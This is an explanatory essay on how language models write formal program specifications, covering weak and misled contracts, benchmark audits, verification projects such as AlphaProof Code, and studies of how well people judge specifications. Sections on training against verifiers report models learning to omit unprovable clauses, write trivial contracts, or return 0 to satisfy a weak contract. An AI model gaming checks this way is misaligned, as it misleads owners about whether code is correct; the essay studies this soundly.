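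A specification can have a postcondition and still constrain a program very little. One method in the collection swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A model's contract for it required only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, so a program that turned "a" into "Q" would pass. The precondition also excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. When Misu and colleagues tested the accepted specifications on correct and altered outputs, only 35.6% accepted most of the correct outputs and rejected most of the altered ones. These automatic verdicts are rough, and matched the judgement of two experienced Java programmers on 67 of 100 sampled specifications.

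The researchers had replaced the class and method names with neutral ones, so the models could only describe what the code did, whether or not that was correct.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models both the code and a description of the problem, without saying whether the code was right. The code was wrong for 903 C programs, so a faithful specification should make their verification fail. Three models produced 1,730 syntactically valid specifications for these programs, and 185 of them (about 11%) let the faulty program pass.

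Only 74 of those 185 were weak, meaning too loose to expose the bug. Wang and colleagues classify the other 111 as misled, meaning that the specification describes the faulty program's behaviour as correct. Contract A would be misled if the owner wanted reading B and the program kept one copy of everything. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, 27 of the 33 specifications that let a bug through were misled. The labels come from running test cases and agree only moderately with human labels, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, anyone who looks only for missing clauses will probably overlook many of the misled specifications.

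### Low scores that don't measure weakness

Other studies report poor results that have little to do with weak specifications. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write specifications for HumanEval in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. To succeed, a specification had to compile, a model had to prove that it accepted all the correct outputs (about 756 per problem on average), and no model could prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the problems and the worst on about 1%.

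Most of the failures came from invalid syntax or unfinished proofs. Specifications written by human experts passed the test on right outputs only 30% of the time when the same model attempted the proofs. Across the six models, 107 specifications passed that test, and the test on wrong outputs eliminated none of them. This is mildly encouraging, but a model first guessed whether the specification accepted each wrong output and attempted a proof only if it guessed yes, so a wrong guess could have let a weak specification pass.

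The testing software can also be at fault. In the experiments by Nair and colleagues, 469 specifications did not pass their behavioural tests. The software reported an error of its own for 357 of these, and there wasn't enough evidence to confirm a real fault in the other 112. One task was to remove duplicates from a list and sort the result. GPT-5.6 correctly wrote a contract that requires ascending order, no repeats and exactly the values in the input. The contract scored zero because Lean couldn't automatically determine whether a given output satisfied it. For example, the contract forbids the output [2,2,5] for the input [5,2,2,5], but the software did not count that output as rejected.

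### The CLEVER result

The most favourable evidence comes from *CLEVER* (2025), a benchmark that adapts 161 of HumanEval's problems to Lean and supplies a reference specification for each. A model has to write its own specification from the English description, prove it equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove it correct. The benchmark looked almost impossible at first, as no system completed all the stages on more than one problem in the original evaluation.

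Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried again with coding agents, which can run Lean, read its error messages and revise their work. In its first run, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 proved its specifications equivalent to only 59 of the 161 references (37%). But when an equivalence proof failed, the agent usually argued that the reference was wrong, and it was usually right. An audit found faults in 80 of the references, and the benchmark's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all. *VERINA* (2025) had already pointed out that scoring specifications by their equivalence to a reference assumes the reference is sound and complete.

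Nair and colleagues describe one such reference, for the area of a triangle. Because of a misplaced condition, it constrains the result only when the base is 0, so it accepts 999 as the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3. People write weak specifications too, even when they are building a specification benchmark.

Sosso and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the agents' specifications were valid, meaning they captured a defensible reading of the description. Claude Code's first run produced valid specifications for 91.3% of the problems. A second run, with written guidance and example tests, reached 97.5%. The figure of 98.8% counts a problem if any of three runs succeeded, and in the third run the agent could offer up to four candidates. Agents using GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 reached 84.5% and 75.2% in their first runs.

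The agents judged whether each specification was valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's verdicts and found them well reasoned, but a misreading shared by the agent that wrote a specification and the agent that judged it might have gone unnoticed. Validity is also a lower standard than adequacy, since contracts A and B would both be valid for the request "remove duplicates". Claude's specification reflected a defensible reading that differed from the reference's in 22 cases in the first run and 31 in the second. The 98.8% shows that Claude can nearly always write a sensible specification for a small problem, but not how often that specification is the one its owner wants.

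The audit also tests the weakening argument directly. Having agents try to write programs and prove them correct against the references exposed only about half of the faulty references. For many of the others, the agents proved a program correct against the faulty reference, and they did so more often when the fault made the reference weaker.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the model started from | How the researchers scored it | Result |
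|---|---|---|---|
| Vempaty and colleagues, reproduced system | a request, with an example that had no postcondition | whether a postcondition was present | 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs had none |
| Vempaty and colleagues, stricter system | a request, with a rule requiring a link to the specification | hidden tests of the finished program | 11.5% and 14.8% of fully verified programs failed |
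| Misu and colleagues | code with its names removed | presence of a postcondition, then altered outputs | 22.7% of accepted specifications had none; 35.6% did well on the outputs |
| Wang and colleagues | a request and faulty code | verification, then test cases | about 11% of well-formed specifications let the bug through |
| Yang and colleagues | a request and correct code | proofs about individual test cases | 28% at best passed; no proof that any of these was weak |
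| Sosso and colleagues | a request alone | agents' judgement, which the researchers inspected for Claude | 91.3% and 97.5% valid in Claude's first two runs |

These percentages can't be averaged into a single rate because their denominators differ. Some are shares of what a verifier accepted, a group in which weak contracts should be overrepresented if the weakening argument is right. The CLEVER percentages are shares of all the problems, whether or not anyone later proved a program correct.

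The models also differ in strength and in how the researchers used them. Misu and colleagues included models as old as GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. The CLEVER agents could compile a draft and fix it before submitting it.

The 94.7% and the 91.3% both concern HumanEval problems and neighbouring versions of Claude Opus, but the prompts differed. The 94.7% comes from a prompt that asked for a working program and showed an example without a postcondition, and the 91.3% from one that asked for a specification. Since the older version could write a sensible specification for nine problems in ten when asked, the missing postconditions are very unlikely to reflect a lack of ability. At least on small, well-described problems, the quality of a specification seems to depend more on what the prompt asks for than on the model's ability.

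These figures all come from exercises and contest problems, not ordinary software projects. The programs are short, and most of the tasks are described more fully than a typical request from a colleague. How often models write weak specifications for large systems is unknown.

### Prompts and misunderstandings

A weak specification can result from the prompt's conventions, a misunderstanding, or optimization against the verifier. These causes need different remedies, even though the finished text may look the same.

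Misu and colleagues provide the best evidence about prompts, because they ran the same six models on the same methods with prompts from different projects. With one project's prompts, 35.7% of the accepted specifications had no postcondition, compared with 2.6% with another's. The first project also allowed up to ten rounds of repair and the second only three, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Even so, missing postconditions are easy to fix, since they nearly disappear when the instructions change and a simple program can check that a postcondition exists.

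The CLEVER audit isolates misunderstanding fairly well because the agent wrote each specification before there was any program to verify, so it had nothing to gain from making the proof easier. In Claude's first run, ten specifications (about 6%) had faults attributed to the agent. Most of Claude's errors of this kind were missing constraints. Written guidance on matters such as edge cases, together with the example tests, cut the ten to two. The errors came back when a prompt asked for several readings of each problem, which pushed the agent towards less natural readings.

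### Optimizing for acceptance

A model can optimize against the verifier within a single session. Many systems give the model the verifier's error message and have it try again. If a proof fails and the model may edit the contract, it can remove the error by deleting the clause that failed. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) uses a repair prompt that treats the contract as frozen and forbids the model to "change, weaken, reorder, or delete clauses", evidently to prevent this.

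Verifiers also accept specifications more readily when they copy the code. Wang and colleagues found that when the code was correct, verification succeeded for 22.7% of specifications written from the code alone, compared with 18.5% of those written from both the code and the description. In one problem, the description builds up a figure layer by layer and asks how many cells it contains. Given both the description and the code, GPT-5.5 defined the count layer by layer, and the verifier couldn't prove that this matched the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1. When the model had only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof went through at once. The copied formula was right because the code was right, but the proof would have gone through just as easily if the program had used the wrong formula.

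Training can make the pressure much stronger. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned the most reward more likely in future. A verifier is an attractive source of reward because it is automatic and, if it works properly, never accepts a false proof.

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add specifications to Dafny code. When the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and verified, the share that verified rose substantially, but the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference kept falling. The model had learned to leave out clauses that Dafny couldn't prove and to write trivial, provable ones. This is the clearest demonstration so far that rewarding acceptance alone produces weak specifications, because both trends appeared in the same training run.

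They then added a reward for specifications that passed two further checks against the reference:

```
reference precondition  ⇒  new precondition
reference precondition  ⇒  (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)
```

The first line requires the new contract to allow every input that the reference allows. The second requires it to guarantee, for those inputs, everything that the reference guarantees. The precondition `requires false` fails the first line whenever the reference allows any input, and `ensures true` fails the second unless the reference also guarantees nothing. An impossible postcondition such as `ensures false` would pass both, but the code would then normally fail to verify and the model would lose the original reward. With the extra reward, quality stopped declining, but the verification rate was slightly lower.

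This repair depends on the quality of the references. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and the researchers kept the ones that Dafny accepted after up to ten rounds of correction. This selection favours weak contracts, and a model can earn the full reward by matching a weak reference. *SpecRL* bases its reward for completeness on tests instead.

Preventing a model from changing the contract doesn't remove the pressure either. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for contracts that came with the tasks. An attempt earned 1 point if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing if it altered the contract. The average score on tasks held back from training rose from 0.022 to 0.581, which looked like rapid progress.

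Tan then examined the outputs for five of those tasks. One contract required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0 without attempting the problem. Another task came with a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model's program just called it, although the contract itself may have been fine. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. When Tan used Claude Opus 4.5 to filter out tasks with unfaithful, revealing or trivial contracts and trained again, the average peaked at 0.247. The filter had also removed easy tasks, so the gap between the two runs doesn't measure the shortcuts' effect either.

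This model wrote no specifications. The experiment shows that when somebody else's weak contract is the target, training favours whatever program satisfies it most easily. It therefore matters who wrote the contracts in a training set and how they selected them.

Both training experiments used small models, so they don't show how strong the effect is in large commercial ones. The effect also depends on the reward, and better feedback can improve specifications instead. Misu and colleagues gave coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, separate scores for how well the precondition and the postcondition handled test cases. With this feedback, the agents wrote good specifications for more of the tasks, as judged by tests they had never seen.

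### Weakness and deception

A weak specification such as `ensures true` is, on its own, poor evidence that a model intended to deceive, though researchers often use convenient words like "hacking" for what happens in training. Houdini, one of the older tools that Misu and colleagues ran, starts with a long list of candidate clauses built from templates and deletes each one that the verifier refutes. Of its accepted specifications, 16.7% had no postcondition. Houdini cannot intend to deceive anyone. It produces empty contracts because it discards whatever fails, and a model trained on acceptance alone can produce them for the same reason.

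Evidence of deception would have to come from outside the contract. For example, a model might identify a necessary clause in its written reasoning, then omit it and assure the owner that the contract is complete. The *Re:Form* experiment can't provide such evidence because Yan and colleagues trained their models to produce the annotated code directly, without written reasoning first.

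## Which parts a person must still review

A large verified program can contain thousands of contracts, and a model may have written any of them badly. A person doesn't have to read them all to find out whether the program does what its owner wants. Most contracts are there to be used in other proofs, and if one is too weak for a proof that relies on it, that proof fails.

### A function and its helper

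Suppose an owner wants reading A of "remove duplicates", which keeps one copy of each element, and doesn't care about order. A function f calls a helper g to sort the list, then goes through the sorted list and copies each number that differs from the one before it. Given [3,1,3], g returns [1,3,3] and f returns [1,3]. f has contract A, and g has the sorting contract, which requires the result to be a rearrangement of the input in ascending order.

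The verifier proves f correct using g's contract, not g's code. Since g's result is a rearrangement of the input, it contains exactly the input's values, and so does f's result. Since g's result is also in ascending order, equal numbers are next to each other, so f skips every repeat.

If someone leaves out the rearrangement clause, g's contract allows g to return the empty list for [3,1,3]. Then f would also return the empty list, which violates contract A, so the verifier reports an error in f even if g's code sorts correctly. If someone leaves out the order clause instead, g's contract allows g to return [3,1,3] unchanged. No two neighbours are equal, so f would copy both 3s, and the verifier would again report an error.

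If g's contract is restored and f's is weakened to contract W, which no longer requires every input element to appear in the result, both functions still verify. No other verified function calls f, so no proof needs the missing clause, and the verifier reports nothing.

A weak top-level contract also means that f needs less from g. To prove W, the verifier needs to know only that g's result is in ascending order and that its elements come from the input. If someone cut g's contract down to those two facts, a version of g that always returns the empty list would verify, and so would f.

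The reasoning behind the proof of f has this shape, where F and G are the two contracts:

```
g meets G
f meets F, provided that g meets G
----------------------------------
f meets F
```

G does not appear in the conclusion, so if F is adequate, the owner gets an acceptable result whatever G is, even if G looks wrong. For example, G might require descending order for a function named Sort. A reviewer would probably object, but f would work just as well, because equal numbers would still be next to each other. A person therefore doesn't need to check whether internal contracts, or the lemmas that support a proof, capture intent. Programmers may still want to read them for other reasons, such as maintaining the code.

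This holds only if the verifier has proved that g meets G. If g comes from an outside library and the verifier assumes this without proof, a person has to check the assumption. If other people's code can call g directly, G is the outermost contract for those callers.

It also matters whether the outer contract constrains the helper. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. In one program, the agent swapped two fields in the step that turns a shared secret into encryption keys. Every proof still passed, and the program completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation of the same protocol, but the first encrypted packet failed. A published standard fixes the order of the fields, and evidently no contract in the program depended on it. So although other code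 called the key-derivation step, proving that code could not expose the error.

### The trusted base

People must still review most of the trusted base, which is everything a proof relies on but does not prove. The proof checker is also part of it, but an error there could make a false proof pass and has nothing to do with intent. Each of the other parts can be wrong in a way that no proof will reveal.

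| Part | Example of a fault | Who is best placed to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Outermost statement | Contract W, when the owner wants reading A | The owner |
| Definitions it uses | "Same values" checks only one direction | Anyone who knows the intended meaning and reads the definition |
| Assumptions | A library function does not do what its contract promises | A specialist in that library |
| Model of the environment | An instruction behaves differently on the real processor | Engineers, by running tests on the hardware |
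| What nobody specified | The program may write customer numbers to a public log | The owner |

Only the outermost statement and the omissions depend directly on the owner's authority. The assumptions and the model of the environment are mostly claims of fact, such as how processor instructions behave, and being the owner gives a person no special knowledge of these.

Definitions deserve particular care because their names can mislead. Here is a shorter way to write a contract for reading A:

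```
ensures NoRepeats(r)
ensures SameValues(s, r)

SameValues(s, r) means:  forall x :: x in s ==> x in r
```

The definition of `SameValues` requires every value in the input to appear in the result, but it doesn't require every value in the result to come from the input. So for [1,2,3,2,4] the contract accepts [1,2,3,4,99]. Because the two `ensures` lines look right, a reader has to look up `SameValues` to find the fault, then any name its definition uses, and so on down to concepts everybody already understands.

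A machine can compile this reading list. It starts from the outermost statement, adds the definition of each name it finds there, and does the same for each added definition until no new names turn up. It leaves out lemmas because they occur in proofs and not in statements. Unproved assumptions also occur in proofs, so the machine has to collect them separately. It can determine exactly which lines a person must read, but not whether those lines are right.

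Language models wrote most of the proofs for libshrincs, an experimental C library for a type of digital signature proposed for Bitcoin. The proofs are written in the proof assistant Rocq. The security argument is about 13,400 lines long, plus some 2,700 lines it shares with the proof about the C code. One command has Rocq check both proofs, and another rejects unfinished proofs and any unproved assumption not on an approved list. That leaves a person to review a few hundred lines of the security argument: the theorem, the definition of a successful forgery, and six assumptions about hash functions, which scramble data in a way that should be hard to reverse.

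One of the developers wrote a tutorial to take reviewers through those lines without any previous knowledge of Rocq. While writing it, the developers discovered that four of the six assumptions were false in a trivial way, because an attacker's program of two lines could break each of them every time. In simplified form, the theorem was a bound like this:

```
chance of forging a signature  ≤  e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅ + e₆
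```

Each e is the chance of breaking one assumption. If any e equals 1, the right-hand side is at least 1, and the bound holds for any signature scheme, even one whose signatures anyone can forge. Rocq had accepted the proof because it was valid. The developers corrected the assumptions and warned that they may not have found every mistake.

The tutorial also points out that the formal definition requires an attacker to choose a message digest, a short fingerprint of a message, before seeing the public key. The usual definition gives attackers more freedom. The restriction is not a mistake, since it matches how the larger Bitcoin scheme uses these signatures, but anyone who wants to use the library elsewhere needs to know about it.

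Omissions are harder to review because the reviewer has no line to read. The reviewer has to think of the requirement independently and then notice that the specification doesn't cover it. The writer can help by listing what the specification leaves out, but the list can include only omissions the writer knows about.

### How many answers an owner must give

The owner's contribution can be small, and we can calculate its minimum. If k equally likely readings of a request remain and the owner answers only yes or no, finding the right reading takes at least log₂ k answers on average.

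To see why, let dᵢ be the number of answers it takes to arrive at reading i. Imagine an owner who tosses a coin for every answer. This owner would arrive at reading i with probability 1/2 multiplied by itself dᵢ times, and the probabilities for all the readings can't add up to more than 1:

```
2^(−d₁) + 2^(−d₂) + … + 2^(−d_k)  ≤  1
```

For a given average d, the left-hand side is smallest when all the dᵢ are equal, and it is then k × 2^(−d). So k × 2^(−d) is at most 1, which means d is at least log₂ k.

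The office door's table had two blank rows, which left four possible functions. Since log₂ 4 = 2, the owner must give two yes-or-no answers, and one for each row is enough. If all eight rows were blank, there would be 256 possible functions and the owner would have to give eight answers. With three equally likely readings, the minimum average is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 answers. The best anyone can do is ask about one reading and, if the answer is no, ask about another, which takes 5/3 answers on average, or about 1.67.

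If some readings are more likely than others, fewer answers may be enough. Suppose the four functions for the door have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the most likely function is asked about first, half the owners need to give only one answer, and the average number of answers falls to 1.75. A model that predicts owners well can therefore save them effort by ordering its questions well. But as long as two readings remain possible, ruling one of them out takes at least one answer.

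The number of answers a person must give depends on the choices the request leaves open, not on the length of the proof. A specification with 100 independent choices, each with two equally likely settings, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible readings and needs 100 answers, whether the proof is a thousand lines long or a million.

The bound covers only the listed readings. An owner might want the office door to open during an alarm only after a guard has looked at the camera. The table has no column for the guard, so this owner can answer both questions and still get a door that doesn't do what they want. More questions about the four listed functions would not help.

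It also assumes that every answer is right. If an owner answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises the chance to about 93%, but requires 30 answers. Repetition helps with slips of attention, but an owner who has misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer three times.

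### AlphaProof Code

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced the largest project so far to divide the work in this way. Its AI agents had proved security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The technical report, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), describes three components. An agent under human guidance writes the specifications in Lean. A formal model describes what each instruction does on AArch64, the architecture of 64-bit ARM processors. A team of agents then writes the proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

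The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model, 0.4% as many. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the summary attached to the company's announcement, gives the lower figure of "over three million lines".

Ganglani (2026) reports in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that people reviewed every specification before any work on the proofs began. This order makes sense because changing a specification can invalidate the proofs that depend on it. The whole project took four weeks.

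News reports also say the agents flagged roughly 1% for human review, but the reports differ on what this is a percentage of. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) applies it to the 6.5 million lines of proof, which would be about 65,000 lines. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) applies it to "the codebase". Either way, this differs from the 26,000 trusted lines.

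The logical structure of a proof determines its trusted base, and a simple program can list it. An agent, by contrast, flags the passages it thinks need attention. If it has misread a security goal, it has no reason to flag the definition in which it made the mistake. Flags can usefully supplement a review of every specification, but could not safely replace one.

The ten theorems include forward secrecy, which protects past messages if a key leaks later, and post-compromise security, which restores protection after an attacker has had temporary access to a device. Cryptographers broadly agree on what these terms mean, so a specialist can judge the formal definitions almost as well as Signal could. Whether the theorems cover everything Signal's users need is a separate question. EconoTimes reports that the proof covers a small command-line program, linked to libsignal, that sets up one-to-one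 sessions and exchanges messages. According to VPNLab, the proof excludes group chats, the phone apps, key generation, use on several devices, and leaks through timing or power consumption. It also assumes that the underlying cryptographic operations are secure.

DeepMind's researchers tested whether their specifications were strong enough to exclude known errors. They put two old Signal bugs back into test copies of the program, and each time the agents proved that the altered program violated one of the security theorems. This test resembles the ones with altered outputs, but it uses mistakes that real programmers made. The results are good evidence that the violated theorems were not vacuous. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were of a known kind.

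### Succinct and CryptoProver

Succinct, which develops cryptographic proof systems, describes the human work in more detail. It had designed VEIL, a method for proving that a computation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. VEIL's security depends on about 30 pages of mathematics that nobody outside the company had reviewed, so Succinct had Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 formalize the main theorems in Lean.

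Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing and checking the trusted base was the main bottleneck for the people involved. This work took dozens of rounds of revision. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read. It also couldn't find a good way to formalize some basic concepts, such as an interactive protocol, so the team designed those by hand.

Some errors were also easy to miss. Claude repeatedly confused the order of "for every" and "there is". "There is a key that opens every lock" implies "for every lock there is a key that opens it", but not the other way round, and in symbols the two differ only in the order of their opening terms. Claude also gave its imaginary attackers too little memory, so in a given round they lacked information that a real attacker would have. A proof that a protocol resists such attackers is valid but establishes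 less than it appears to.

The proofs needed far less supervision because Lean rejects incorrect ones. Trying to prove the theorems also revealed an error in the paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger form of privacy for one protocol than the protocol provides. The formalization took people one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas Dalal considers a factor of ten common. He recommends writing the trusted base by hand and using the model only for proofs.

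One of his observations qualifies the advice to ignore internal lemmas. When a mistake in the trusted base had weakened a theorem, Claude sometimes still proved the paper's stronger version as an internal step. An internal result stronger than the outermost statement can therefore be a sign that the statement is missing something. A tool could look for such cases and report them, so nobody would need to read the lemmas to benefit from this.

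CryptoProver, a system described in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), explicitly separates outer specifications from inner ones. People supply the contracts of the functions that outside programs will call and a fixed library of definitions and assumptions. An agent writes all the specifications and proofs in between, and Verus checks the result. Given the contracts and library, the system verified production libraries in hours without changing their executable code.

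The paper warns that when an agent writes specifications as well as proofs, the verifier may accept its work even if the agent has changed the original claim or assumptions. Such changes are easy to detect automatically. Once people have approved the outer contracts and the trusted library, a program can compare the final text with the approved text and reject any difference.

### Proofs in mathematics

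Mathematicians face the same division of work, often with much shorter statements. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He made the proof with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which nobody could review in the ordinary way.

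The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Their checks matched four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the week before. The first was whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one. The others were whether Lean accepts the code, whether the theorem proved is the advertised one, and whether the proof depends on an error in Lean's kernel. Only the first question concerns intent. It was easy to answer because the statement was already in Mathlib, which is public and used by many mathematicians, and nobody had written it to suit this proof.

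In less prominent cases, a single person may do this review. For the mathematics paper *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), the author chose the questions and had AI agents find the proofs, draft the text and formalize the results. The author then checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Some results from earlier papers are hypotheses in the formal version, so a reader who relies on theorems that use them must also trust those results.

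If nobody has settled the formal statements carefully beforehand, people must review them after the proofs arrive, and a backlog can build up. Left to Solve, a website that lists 45,232 open problems, invites people to have their AI agents work on them. News coverage on 1 December credited it with 2,616 solutions. According to Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), thousands of submissions that had passed the mechanical check still needed someone to decide what they showed, and reviewers had already classified many as answering the wrong question.

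### Approving a statement of intent

Most owners of ordinary software can't read Lean or Verus. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents a prototype for them, developed with Microsoft Research. An AI assistant reads the team's code, asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask, and records the answers in a plain-language document called an intent artifact. Two reviewers must approve this document before the assistant turns what it can into Verus contracts. Verus then checks the agent's code against the contracts, and tests cover the remaining requirements, such as those involving user interfaces and outside libraries. If the requirements contradict one another, the team is told and must decide how to resolve the contradiction.

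GitHub Next wants to avoid what it calls "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification and produces statements that verify but rule out almost nothing. When such a statement is internal, some outer proof will usually fail and expose it, as happened with the helper g. A weak statement at the outermost level passes unnoticed, so approval by two reviewers is most valuable there.

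The project's example of a plain requirement is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is a digital pass. This requirement is as weak as contract W, because a program that never issues a token satisfies it. It also leaves open whether an administrator's existing token should stop working as soon as they lose that status or remain valid until it expires. A yes-or-no question to the team would settle this. Reviewers who approve the sentence unchanged have not decided either point.

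Even a good intent artifact must still be translated from plain language into Verus, and reviewers who read only the artifact rely on the assistant to have translated it correctly. Someone who reads Verus could check the translation, or the system could show the reviewers examples of behaviour that the formal contract allows, for them to approve or reject.

### Small percentages and large amounts of reading

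A low percentage can still leave a lot to review. One per cent of six million lines is 60,000 lines. The percentage also depends on the length of the proof. If DeepMind's agents had written 13 million lines to prove the same theorems, the trusted share would have fallen from 0.4% to 0.2%, but reviewers would have had the same 26,000 lines to read.

Suppose a specialist can review 100 lines of formal specification in an hour. This rate is invented to give a sense of scale, and dense definitions may take much longer.

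| Lines to review | Hours at 100 lines an hour | Forty-hour weeks for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (about the size of the libshrincs list) | 3 | less than one day |
| 1,000 (a full cryptographic protocol, by Dalal's estimate) | 10 | a quarter of a week |
| 26,000 (the trusted base of AlphaProof Code) | 260 | 6.5 |
| 65,000 (1% of its proof) | 650 | about 16 |

Two people could read the 26,000 lines once in a four-week project, but they would have little time for anything else. Succinct's experience suggests that one reading is not enough. Its team went over a much smaller trusted base dozens of times and noticed most of the errors only after Claude built a tool that showed each formal statement next to its English version.

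Some lines also need closer review than others. Engineers can test much of a processor model automatically by running the same instructions on a real chip. They can also reuse the model for the next program, so that only the new program's own specifications need a fresh review. A definition of what an attacker can do may be only ten lines long, but engineers have no chip to test it against, and one omission can weaken every theorem that uses it.

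## How well people judge specifications

Leaving the outermost contract to a person helps only if that person notices when it is wrong. In the experiments so far, people approved many faulty specifications and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

### Rules about time

Two of the experiments used temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time. Engineers use it to specify robots and control systems. In linear temporal logic, `always(x)` means that x holds at every moment from now on, and a formula without such a word applies only to the present moment. Suppose the owner of the office door wants it open whenever the fire alarm sounds. The correct formula is `always(alarm => open)`. The shorter `alarm => open` looks right but covers only the moment the system starts, so if the alarm is silent then, the door may stay shut in every later fire.

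In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to write such formulas, and the most common mistake was leaving out "always". They used a first round with 90 students to find promising questions, then tested three more groups. The percentages are shares of answers that were wrong.

| Group | Reading: formula to English | Writing: English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
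| 29 researchers who had met the logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 later students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

A reviewer mainly reads specifications, which is easier than writing them. Even so, the researchers misread about one short formula in seven. One frequent error concerned "x until y", which in this logic guarantees that y eventually happens. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 researchers thought y might never happen.

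A reviewer must work out what a formula permits as well as translate it correctly. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits. They showed 62 people starting positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a specification that restricted one team's moves. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether it allowed a plan that loses.

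On average, participants got 45% of the answers right. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants did well on the valid specifications. On those that allowed a losing plan, which are weak in the sense used here, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The same habit would lead a reader to approve contract W for "remove duplicates", because the output the owner wants satisfies it.

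Some participants saw the formula written out in English or drawn as a decision tree. They preferred the English, but neither format measurably improved their accuracy. The 13 people who knew formal methods were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, although participants with more familiarity tended to score somewhat higher. Most of the others were new to the notation, and everyone was new to the game, so an engineer reviewing a familiar system may do better. There was little earlier evidence to compare with these results. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers claiming that people can interpret such specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

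### Postconditions for Python functions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to reviewing an AI-written contract. The participants were 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each one saw ten short functions with postconditions that older OpenAI models had written. Participants could assume that the code was right, and had to judge whether the postcondition described it correctly.

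Participants recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do better.

One function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. These are its two postconditions, where `ret` is the result:

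```
correct:    all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret)
            and ret == sorted(set(ret))

incorrect:  ret == sorted([v for v in l1
                           if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the function should return [1]. The incorrect postcondition goes through the first list and collects each value that is also in the second list and occurs once in the result. It collects the 1 twice, compares [1,1] with [1], and rejects the right answer. Only 10% of participants noticed the error. The function's description included two examples, but the postcondition accepts the right answer for both because neither has a repeated value in the first list.

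The correct postcondition fared much better, with 92% approving it. They were right by the experiment's definition, under which a postcondition is correct if it never rejects an output the function should return. But this one accepts the empty list for every input, because nothing in it requires a shared element to appear. (So does the incorrect one: if the result is empty, no value occurs in it once, and the collected list is empty too.)

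The 49% therefore measures how well people detect contracts that are too strong. The evidence for contracts that are too weak is less direct. Participants also rated how fully each postcondition described the function, and Kaufman and colleagues compared the ratings for correct postconditions with a measure of how many bugs each could catch. The correlation was 0.18, which shows a slight ability to tell stronger contracts from weaker ones.

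These rates make a single approval weak evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contracts are incorrect and a reader performs as the participants did:

```
correct contracts approved:     900 × 0.739 ≈ 665
incorrect contracts approved:   100 × 0.510 = 51
incorrect share of approvals:   51 / 716 ≈ 7%
```

The review reduced the share of incorrect contracts from 10% to 7% but also rejected 235 correct ones. A second reader would help less than this arithmetic suggests if both readers find the same contracts hard to judge. For the function on shared elements, 92% approved the correct postcondition and 90% approved the incorrect one, so even several approvals would barely have helped tell them apart.

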